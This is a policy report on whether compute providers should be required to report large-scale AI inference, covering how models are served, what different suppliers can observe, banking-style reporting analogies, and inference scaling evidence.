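# Reporting Obligations for Compute Providers That Supply Large-Scale AI Inference

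## How AI models are served and what each supplier can see

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models run them on specialised chips in data centres, and often rent those chips from other firms. A compute provider is a firm that supplies large amounts of this computing power to customers or to its own AI teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest. Because every widely used AI service has to run on somebody's machines, researchers and some governments have looked to compute providers for information about AI that does not depend on the AI companies' own accounts. One way to get this information is a reporting obligation, which legally requires a provider to inform a public authority when it supports AI work above some scale.

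Much of the debate over reporting obligations for compute providers has concerned building models. Whether these obligations should also cover running finished models is less settled, and no law in force appears to impose a general obligation of this kind. Any answer depends on how models reach their users and what the firms involved can observe.

### Training, inference and the path of a request

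Training is the computation that produces a model. Software feeds the model very large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A developer trains a model once, apart from later refinements, and then runs it for months for outside users and its own staff. The firm that runs a model for a particular use is its deployer, which may also be the developer.

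Both kinds of work are arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Each calculation is called an operation, and a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (OP/s). An accelerator is a chip built for this work. Nvidia's H100, the usual point of comparison, runs at roughly 2,000 trillion OP/s on 8-bit numbers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer within a data centre, often holding several accelerators, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work on jobs together.

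Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's chat assistant where a parcel is. The retailer's app adds its own instructions and perhaps the order history, then sends the whole text to a model endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns answers. A key attached to the message identifies the retailer's account. Software at the endpoint checks the key and splits the text into tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The endpoint counts the tokens because many business customers pay by the token.

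Routing software then picks a cluster that has the model loaded and spare capacity, possibly in another region. The model's parameters sit in the accelerators' memory, and a large model needs several accelerators working together to fit. The chips process the prompt, then compute one token at a time, appending each to the text, until the answer is complete. To keep costs down, they process many customers' requests at once. The tokens travel back through the endpoint to the app, where the shopper reads that the parcel is in Leeds.

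When a retailer uses a hosted AI model to serve shoppers, the retailer knows who each shopper is. The company that operates the model's endpoint can see the retailer's account and the text sent to and from the model. If a different company owns the chips, it may know only that one of its customers was using them heavily.

### Six ways of supplying the machines

The number of firms between the end user and the chips depends on how the deployer gets its computing power. The simplest supplier is a data center landlord, which provides floor space, cooling and electricity to a tenant that brings its own machines. The landlord knows the tenant's name, how much power the tenant has contracted for and how much it draws, and the landlord's staff may notice what hardware is delivered. The landlord does not ordinarily see what the machines compute.

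Other providers rent out the machines themselves. Some customers rent whole physical servers, called bare machines, and install all the software. In the more familiar cloud arrangement, Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), customers run their own programs on rented computers, which are often virtual ones that the provider's software creates and manages. Heim and colleagues studied what providers of rented compute record, using six providers' privacy policies (including those of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, Google Cloud and the chip-rental firm CoreWeave) and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The evidence is getting old and the sample is small, but providers need the kinds of records it describes for billing and maintenance anyway.

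Providers hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a determined customer can fake. They also know which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify because the provider's own systems produce the bill. Providers track power consumption and traffic between nodes to maintain the equipment, and some also record how busy each accelerator and its memory are. By design, they typically cannot retain or inspect customers' code and data, so an IaaS provider does not ordinarily know which model a customer is running. Whether telemetry (routine hardware measurements) can distinguish inference from training is a separate technical question. Providers of bare machines tend to have even less information, because none of their software needs to run underneath the customer's.

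In a managed model service, the provider runs the model and the customer only sends requests. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock both sell access to other companies' models this way. The provider knows which model is running, which account is using it and how many tokens it processes. Prompts and answers also pass through its machines, although contracts and privacy rules may bar it from keeping or reading them. It usually does not know who the customer's own users are. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer pre-configured models from their definition of a compute provider, but note that the same governance tools could help if regulators wanted to cover them. The exclusion was reasonable for a paper concerned chiefly with customers running their own frontier-scale workloads. But a reporting duty on inference that used the same definition would leave out managed model services,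 the suppliers with the most information.

A marketplace resells other firms' computing capacity. It knows who the buyer is and takes the payment, while the machine's owner may see only the hours of use, the power consumption, and the marketplace as its customer. Unless their contract says otherwise, neither firm has all of this information.

Ordinary rentals can be layered in the same way. CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported over 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of active power in its results for the third quarter of 2026 and mentioned further diversifying the "portfolio of providers" behind its contracted power (CoreWeave, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to rent about $41 billion of Nvidia capacity from a firm called Lambda. Either side can cancel most of that deal if Lambda fails to secure the lease on the building in time, according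 to Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). A single Claude request could therefore involve a landlord, a chip-rental firm, a developer and an app maker, each with different information.

Finally, a developer can run its own data centres, as Google and Meta do. It then has full knowledge of how its models are served, and no independent company supplies its computing. Heim and colleagues count such firms as compute providers too, so that an AI company could not escape oversight by classing its use as internal. Anthropic, which has mostly rented its computing, plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, now also rents out part of its capacity to two competitors, Anthropic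 and Google.

| Arrangement | What the supplier ordinarily knows | What it ordinarily does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Building with power and space | Tenant, contracted power, power drawn | Chip use, type of work, model, prompts |
| Bare machines | Customer, machine type and number, hours, power, network volume | Type of work, model, prompts; often chip utilisation |
| IaaS | The same, plus traffic between nodes and sometimes chip utilisation | Customer's code and data, hence model and prompts |
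| Managed model service | Customer account, model name, tokens; prompts pass through its systems | The customer's own end users |
| Marketplace | Buyer, price, hours sold | Power and hardware measurements, which stay with the machine's owner |
| Developer's own data centre | All of the above for its own services | End users behind other firms' apps |

These are typical cases, and the rows for landlords and marketplaces follow from who operates which equipment more than from any survey.

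One company can occupy several rows. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and also resell Claude, as the Hindustan Times notes. When Anthropic rents Amazon's chips to serve Claude, Amazon can see the account, the number of chips and the hours used. When a bank buys the same model through Amazon's own service, conceivably running on the same chips, Amazon knows that the customer is the bank, that the model is Claude, and how many tokens were processed.

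### How inference behaves as a load

A large training run is a single job. Meta, for example, trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why training looks like a big industrial plant to a power company. Thousands of accelerators run in lockstep near full power for days or months, and their power use drops suddenly when they all pause to synchronise. The operator schedules the run and can anticipate these drops.

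Inference consists of many small, unrelated jobs. Demand rises in the morning, falls at night, differs between weekdays and weekends, and jumps when a product launches. Operators respond by adding or removing copies of the model and routing requests between regions. Live requests need immediate processing, and operators don't know how much computation each will take until the model finishes its response. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, describe inference fleets as many smaller deployments, typically of 10 to 30 megawatts (MW) each, compared with 300 MW to 10 GW for training campuses. The same paper also puts the power demand of inference data centres in the hundreds of megawatts, so the 10 to 30 MW range is best read as typical of today's deployments, not as a limit.

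Inference requests are independent of one another, so a deployer can route them to as many sites and suppliers as it likes. A training run is harder to split between two cloud companies because the chips must exchange results constantly. When a deployer splits its requests, each provider handles only a fraction of the service, and a provider whose traffic drops cannot tell whether total usage fell or requests moved to a competitor.

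The daily rhythm applies to live services, not to all inference. Bashir and colleagues separate real-time uses from offline work, such as transcribing video or summarising documents, which operators can postpone to a quiet hour. Developers' own use is also growing, including their use of coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps. According to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. Price is a loose proxy for computation, and that pace cannot last long. Still, this inference has no outside customer, so a provider that counted only sales of AI services would leave it out.

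Developers also switch chips between kinds of work. In its S-1, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. A rental contract for a hundred thousand chips is therefore poor evidence of how many will serve users.

### Inference's share of AI compute

The best figures on compute use cover individual developers. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D took the larger share. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to S-1 figures compiled by Tom's Hardware. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that, or at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude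 accounted for up to another $640 million.

Anthropic's inference share fell even though its revenue rose fourteenfold over the same year. A chip shortage is part of the explanation. Anthropic says customer demand consistently exceeded the compute it had, so the 27% reflects what the company allotted to customers, not what they would have used. Its accounts also place internal use of Claude under R&D, together with training. If that use were counted as inference, the share would be higher, but the published figures don't show by how much.

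The estimate that inference makes up about half of OpenAI's compute also needs adjusting, because the models Microsoft hosts on Azure run on Microsoft's compute, which is outside OpenAI's operational control and presumably outside its reported totals. Including that compute might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All of the added compute is inference, so the central estimate would raise inference's share for OpenAI's models from about half to about 60%. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are also not directly comparable, because Anthropic pays for the compute behind cloud-hosted Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

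Estimates of inference's share of global AI compute conflict. Activant Capital, an investment firm that had already argued that inference would become the dominant workload, estimates that it accounts for roughly two thirds, up from one third in 2023. Bashir and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that inference was still a minority of AI compute energy. The leading developers' financial records are not enough to resolve this, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, rank advertisements or serve freely downloadable models, and how much of that counts as AI inference depends partly on the definition. Activant's estimate may be right, but it would be unwise to base a threshold on it.

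Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate doesn't cover how owners used the chips.

### Who holds the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its count converts different chips into H100-equivalents using their peak 8-bit speed and does not capture every owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, a reporting duty on these five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute.

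It would reach a smaller part of the market that supplies developers. Meta keeps most of its chips for itself, and about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving Google's own Gemini models to companies. Specialist providers have grown, and CoreWeave's active power in September 2026 was not far below OpenAI's total of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic's compute deals are spread across many suppliers. Tom's Hardware totals them at roughly $800 billion from the S-1, and close to half of that value is with Broadcom, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda and AMD. The total mixes minimum commitments, maximums and estimates, and Broadcom and AMD are listed as lessors or sellers of equipment, so they may never operate the machines.

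## What a reporting duty is and who would owe it

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send specified information to an authority without being asked. A law that creates one has to define what counts as a report, what triggers it, what it contains, when it is due and the penalty for not filing. When several firms stand between a chip and the person using it, the law also has to settle which of them reports.

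The penalty is an important and easily underrated part of a reporting duty. Much of the thinking about compute providers borrows from American banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

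### Reporting compared with related duties

Suppose a cloud firm rents 20,000 accelerators to an AI laboratory. Under a record-keeping rule, the firm stores the contract, the hours and the power readings, and hands them over only when an authority asks. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, it checks who the laboratory is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Under a verification rule, it compares what the laboratory said it would run with what the hardware measurements suggest is running. Enforcement means acting on a breach, usually by closing the account. Under a licensing rule, the rental, or the sale of the chips, cannot go ahead without the authority's permission. A pure reporting duty is much lighter than a licence because the authority learns about the rental but does not have to approve it.

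Governments can require reporting in place of a licence. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a rule on overseas access to advanced chips. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), shipments of controlled chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, now need a licence. The rule excludes certain recipients with US headquarters, but the exclusion comes with monthly reporting obligations.

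Heim and colleagues give the most developed account of what compute providers could do for regulators, and they name four roles. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft and services from disruption. As record keepers, they would mostly organise data they already collect for billing and maintenance. As verifiers, they would actively check a customer's identity, the type of work it runs or the amount of compute it uses, so KYC is partly verification and partly record keeping. As enforcers, they would restrict access. A provider can easily cut off an account, but on rented machines it cannot cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

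Heim and colleagues treat reporting as related to a provider's other capacities, such as record-keeping and verification, but separate from them. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep its information to itself and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. Regulators could require reports without a prior request in cases such as a customer's very large training run. The separation is useful because a government can require reporting without the other capacities, or the reverse. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order on AI that they use as their case study, required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' existence and location, which involves no customer records. A later order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The quality of reports about customers, however, depends on the other capacities. A provider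 that keeps no usage records has little to report, and one that verifies nothing can only pass on what its customers told it.

For inference, the most serious gap in this framework is that it excludes managed model services, whose suppliers know most about what the chips are doing. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, about $7.8 billion, through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The figure is not broken down to show how much came through services in which the cloud firm itself runs the model, but it gives a sense of how much inference the framework could leave out.

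The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for US cloud firms with foreign customers, has a similar problem. Its definition of IaaS depends on whether the customer can run software "that is not predefined", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains. A bank that sends prompts to a hosted model does not choose the software that runs there, so the service would seem to fall outside the definition. The definition also mentions managed products, though, which leaves some room for argument. Egan and Heim exclude inference from their KYC scheme but acknowledge that overseeing it might be a future policy tool.

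### Two kinds of report

US banks send the Treasury two kinds of report, one of which is automatic. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a bank must report any deposit, withdrawal or other transaction involving more than $10,000 in cash. It has 15 days to file, according to eCFR's *Filing of reports*. The amount alone triggers the report, so the bank files even when a used-car dealer deposits an ordinary day's takings.

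The other kind depends on judgement. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* covers transactions of at least $5,000 where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer arranged the transaction to avoid a report, that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or that it is out of character for the customer. In the last two cases, the duty applies only if the bank has looked into the transaction and found no reasonable explanation. The bank then has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect, and must telephone the police at once if the matter is urgent. It must keep the supporting documents for five years and may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects it from being sued for filing one.

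The Treasury can lower the normally fixed cash threshold in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In September 2026 it renewed such an order for money transmitters, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, which must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. That month the Treasury was also considering raising thresholds for banks generally and taking account of how long a bank has known its customer, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported.

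The trigger for an automatic report on inference would have to be a quantity over a period, such as accelerator-hours or tokens per account per month, because a deployed model answers requests continuously. A cash deposit is a single event with an amount attached, but the banking rule does something similar when it adds up a customer's cash transactions in a day. A managed model service could produce the report from its billing system. An IaaS provider could count the chips and the hours but would not ordinarily know that the customer was running inference.

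Legislators could deal with this by requiring the provider to ask customers what they are using the accelerators for, or to work it out from hardware measurements. They could also require a report on every large user of accelerators, whatever the work. That last option is closest to the cash rule, under which the bank does not need to know what the money is for. It would be cheap to run and hard to dispute, but the reports would mix inference with training and scientific computing, and someone else would have to separate them.

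Egan and Heim list warning signs that could prompt a suspicion-based report: unclear funding, traffic from a country of concern, requests for far more compute than leading models typically need, and use that does not match the customer's stated purpose. They wrote the list with model development in mind, but some of it also applies to inference. For example, a customer might say it runs a support assistant for a Dutch retailer, yet its load stays flat through the night and grows tenfold in a week. There may be an innocent explanation, such as overnight processing of old documents, but the provider would have to ask and then decide whether it believed the answer.

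The analogy with banks weakens for reports based on suspicion. A bank's suspicious activity report has to be relevant to a possible violation of law, but running a model for ten million people is lawful, so scale alone gives a provider no grounds for suspicion. Suspicion-based reporting makes sense where another law already defines the offense, as sanctions, export controls and computer-crime statutes do. If a government wants to know about all large-scale inference, it needs automatic reporting above a threshold set in advance. Publishing that threshold encourages customers to split their work to stay under it, as bank customers did.

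### Who should owe the duty

Three kinds of firm could owe the reporting duty: the hardware operator, which controls the accelerators; the deployer, which puts the model to use; and the seller of the service, which contracts with and bills the deployer. Sometimes one company fills all three roles, and sometimes each role belongs to a different firm, possibly in a different country.

| Arrangement | Hardware operator | Seller of the service | Deployer |
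|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its model from its own data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer, and firms building on its model |
| Whole cluster leased to one laboratory | Cloud firm | Laboratory | Laboratory, and firms building on its model |
| Reseller with no hardware | Owner of the machines | Reseller | Reseller's customer |
| Landlord supplying space and power | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, or its customers |
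| Managed service hosting an open-weight model | The service, or a cloud firm it rents from | The service | Thousands of customers |
| Foreign provider with domestic users | Foreign provider | Foreign provider, or a local sales company | Domestic firms and individuals |

When Google answers a question with its Gemini model from its own data centre, it makes little difference which of the three labels the law uses, because Google holds all the information under each of them. Firms that build on Gemini know only their own share. However, a duty on firms that supply compute "to customers" would miss Google's own service. Heim and colleagues close this loophole by counting internal provision as compute provision. Egan and Heim suggest more tentatively that large companies using their own compute could also keep records, and call for more research on the point. Even a well-drafted duty gives a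 government less here than elsewhere, because the appeal of asking compute providers was that they are separate from the AI company, and here the two are the same firm.

One way to reach such firms is to attach the duty to the building. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines an AI data centre as a facility of more than 50 megawatts that houses infrastructure for inference, training or related work. The House version would require these facilities to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill's subject is the environment, but its definition does not require a customer, so it covers self-supply. The definition would fit inference less well than training, because the typical inference deployments that Bashir and colleagues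 describe draw 10 to 30 megawatts, and many would fall below the threshold unless they shared a site with others.

When a provider leases a whole cluster to one laboratory, two companies are again involved. Amazon's Rainier campus, for instance, is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint. Amazon would know how many chips were in use and for how long, and Anthropic would know how much of that use was inference. If only Amazon reports, the authority gets a reliable total but can't tell how much of it was inference. If only Anthropic reports, the authority gets that breakdown, but nobody has checked it.

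So the natural arrangement is to require reports from both the cloud firm and the laboratory and compare them. Suppose the cloud firm reports 14 million accelerator-hours for a month, and the laboratory reports 9 million for inference and 5 million for everything else. The totals match, which is useful because the laboratory cannot omit a large service from its report without leaving hours unexplained. But it could still move hours between the two categories, and the comparison would not catch it. Heim and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for training, in which the customer declares its use and the provider flags anything inconsistent.

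According to Mint, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036 and pay any shortfall, so Amazon could bill it for more compute than it used. Reports should therefore be based on measured use. Mint also reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, though its shares carry no votes and it has no board seat. With that much money at stake, Amazon would be a strange choice to file secret reports of suspicion about Anthropic. An automatic report is easier to trust because it leaves the provider little to decide.

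When a reseller owns no hardware, the owner of the machines has the usage measurements, but only the reseller has the customer's name. A developer that rents through five resellers could appear in the owner's reports as five unrelated companies, or not at all.

For resold compute, the 2024 BIS proposal would make the firm at the top of the chain responsible. US cloud providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers also identify customers and report, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). The definition of a foreign reseller, quoted in a legal summary on Mondaq, covers any foreign person that opens an account to provide the capacity to someone else, even if that person owns no machines. Egan and Heim would similarly have providers look into sublessors where relevant, and the November 2026 rule may push suppliers to find out about their customers' customers. Placing the duty on the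 hardware owner seems better, since it can refuse to supply a reseller that will not cooperate. However, resellers may then have to show their customer lists to a company that could compete for those customers. They could instead send the names straight to the authority, with a contract number that links them to the owner's measurements.

Landlords look like poor candidates for the main reporting duty. A landlord knows who its tenant is and how much power the tenant uses, but the tenant operates the chips, and the landlord has no way of learning more. AI rules are already relevant to landlords, however. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a law firm's advisory for data centres that host other companies' chips, recommends that they attend to export compliance and contract terms.

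A narrow duty might still be worthwhile, requiring a landlord to notify the authority once, when a tenant contracts for more than a set amount of power for AI equipment. The notice would not cover inference, but it would help with the self-supply problem. When a developer owns its chips and rents the hall, the landlord is the only other company in a position to tell the authority that a large installation exists.

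An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. When a managed service hosts such a model, the developer may not know who is using it or how much. Each customer knows its own use, but that use is likely to be small. If 5,000 customers each process 200 million tokens in a month, the service processes a trillion tokens in total, but a reporting duty on deployers above 10 billion tokens a month would produce no reports.

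The seller should owe the duty here, though the definitions discussed above tend to leave it out. If the seller rents its machines, the cloud firm that supplies them would also see a large user and might have to report it. Both reports would then describe the same inference, so the seller's report should name its supplier. Otherwise the authority could count that inference twice. A law that puts the duty on "the deployer" should also say whether it means the seller, which runs the model, or the customer, which decides what the model is for. If it doesn't, each could assume that the other is filing.

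An American reporting duty may be hard to enforce against foreign providers. According to another summary on Mondaq, the 2024 BIS proposal does not, on its face, apply to cloud providers outside the United States. Suppose a company in Singapore serves American users from machines in Malaysia. An American authority may have little direct power over the operator. It has more power over a seller with a subsidiary, contracts or payments in the United States. It can also reach American businesses that buy the service, but each can report only its own purchases, so the seller is again the most useful target. A free service with no American presence could probably ignore the duty.

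The seller would also have to state whose use its report covers. Billing addresses locate business customers only roughly, and those customers' users even less accurately. Hardware operators avoid that problem because a machine has a location, but a duty on domestic operators would cover different activity. A US duty, for example, would include a data centre in Virginia that serves customers in Jakarta but not one in Jakarta that serves customers in Virginia. The better choice for a government depends on whether it cares more about what runs on its territory or what reaches its residents.

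A duty on domestic operators alone would also give deployers a reason to move their work abroad. Heim and colleagues worry about AI work moving to countries with weaker oversight, and inference is easier to move than training. Countries address the same problem in banking by binding their own banks to a shared standard. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes 40 recommendations that its members write into their own laws. Egan and Heim want the United States to seek similar alignment for compute, so that foreign providers would owe comparable reports in their own countries.

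## Why report inference as well as training

Laws that use computation to select AI models for scrutiny count the computation spent on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Training compute is well suited to this purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that leading models require a great deal of it, that developers can estimate the amount before they start, and that a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

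Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the main threshold regimes and found that none address inference, which slightly overstates the gap. Under the code of practice accompanying the EU Act, an increase in inference compute is a reason to update a model's safety report (Kwon and Casper 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). But that duty falls on the developer, who also judges whether the increase matters.

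The case for making compute providers report inference rests on four claims, some stronger than others: part of a model's capability now comes from computation done when someone uses it, the size of a deployment affects how much harm it can do, outsiders cannot see what developers run in-house, and providers' records can be used to check what developers say about themselves.

### Capability bought at the time of use

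Inference scaling means getting better results from a trained model by using more computation each time it runs. A model can work through many intermediate steps before answering, or write many answers and keep the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling, and derives a pattern that experiments had already shown, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. So if going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds five points to a score, the next five points take a total of 100,000 tokens, and the five after that take a million.

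The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this does to training thresholds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from earlier studies which suggest that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more training. He turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

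A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below both legal thresholds. If it runs with 10,000 times the usual inference, the extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations. Using the ends of the range instead of 0.7 gives 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations, and even the low end is well above the EU threshold.

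The main weakness of this argument, which Ord acknowledged, is that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more computation doesn't help. He thought developers were quickly increasing the amount of inference these techniques could use before reaching it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested how far extra inference helps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to twelve leading models on seven sets of hard tasks. They gave the models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. For the five sets outside cybersecurity, the average gains over the usual budget were:

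| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
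| HealthBench (clinical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied between models by almost as much as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems. The two software results are weak evidence of a ceiling, because the extended budgets were less than double the usual ones. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

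In half of the runs, the test software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. This feedback raised the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Real users often can't provide it, but someone breaking into a computer network gets it automatically, because each attempt either works or fails. On AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

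So Ord was right that one model can have noticeably different capabilities at different budgets. The example of the small model that climbs past the threshold has less support. McFadyen and colleagues tested leading models, not small ones, and on FrontierMath the two oldest levelled off earlier than their successors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives a general reason, which is that a model too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures however many attempts it gets, while a competent one can reach some correct lines of reasoning. If so, training compute still determines much of what inference can add, and a training threshold remains useful.

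Researchers also disagree about how much of AI's recent progress comes from using more compute at inference. In essays listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that most recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute on each use, though he concedes there that inference scaling helps with only some capabilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

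Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI and human work on tasks of the length at which each model succeeds half the time. The ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen from one leading model to the next. But a constant ratio still means more spending per task, because newer models can complete longer tasks. If a model costs the same fraction of a person's pay on both, a sixteen-hour job costs sixteen times as much to run as a one-hour job.

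Reporting total inference volume would still not be a good fix for training thresholds. Ord roughly estimates that a model of GPT-4's class has 10¹² parameters and that a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long, so one answer takes around 10¹⁵ operations. Using 100,000 times as many operations on one important problem would bring the total to 10²⁰, or about 14 hours on a single H100 at peak speed, though a model that size would need to be spread over several chips. A provider would not notice this amount of compute in a monthly total.

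Ord doubts that thresholds can be extended to cover inference. He argues that current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas one that counted inference would depend on how the object was used. Reports of inference volume would at least detect a firm that multiplied the compute it used for every answer it sells, since that would take many more chips.

### Scale as a guide to harm

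Once a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more inference compute lets a model process data faster and run in many instances at once, which would help someone mount a cyber attack, manipulate a market or spread disinformation.

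A chatbot that helps people with recipes and homework and has 100 million users would process 100 billion tokens a day if each user averaged 1,000. Any rule based on volume would put it near the top of the list, even though nobody is doing anything wrong. Its mistakes could still affect many people. If one user in 100,000 received seriously harmful medical advice on a given day, that would be 1,000 people, and a bad update would reach everyone at about the same time. A government could reasonably want to know about such a service, but it would already know from news coverage. A provider's report would add where the machines are and how fast the load is growing, a useful but modest addition.

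A small group might instead use a model to break into one company's network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests on two simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate one. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau in the range tested, although McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models leveled off in a 32-step exercise. They allowed at most 100 million tokens per attempt, a thousandth of what the chatbot uses in a day.

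AISI found in controlled tests that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, when directed to and given network access, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reaches the conclusion in its title but adds that future tests probably need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Without such tests, it is hard to know how far these results apply to well-defended companies.

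An attacker could also make a thousand attempts of 100 million tokens each. That would equal the chatbot's daily traffic, and the two customers might look much the same in the provider's records. Judging customers by volume would therefore flag the harmless service, miss the single attack, and fail to distinguish a large campaign from a popular app.

An authority cannot reliably infer the number of model copies running from accelerator-hours. Ord notes that if a developer uses a hundred times as much inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. An authority that knew only the accelerator-hours could not tell whether they were used for a million quick answers or ten thousand long investigations.

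The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker makes a broader criticism of compute as a proxy for risk. As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a case that supports her, in which MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when its users set it to look for the most poisonous compounds instead of the least. Specialised models like this may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

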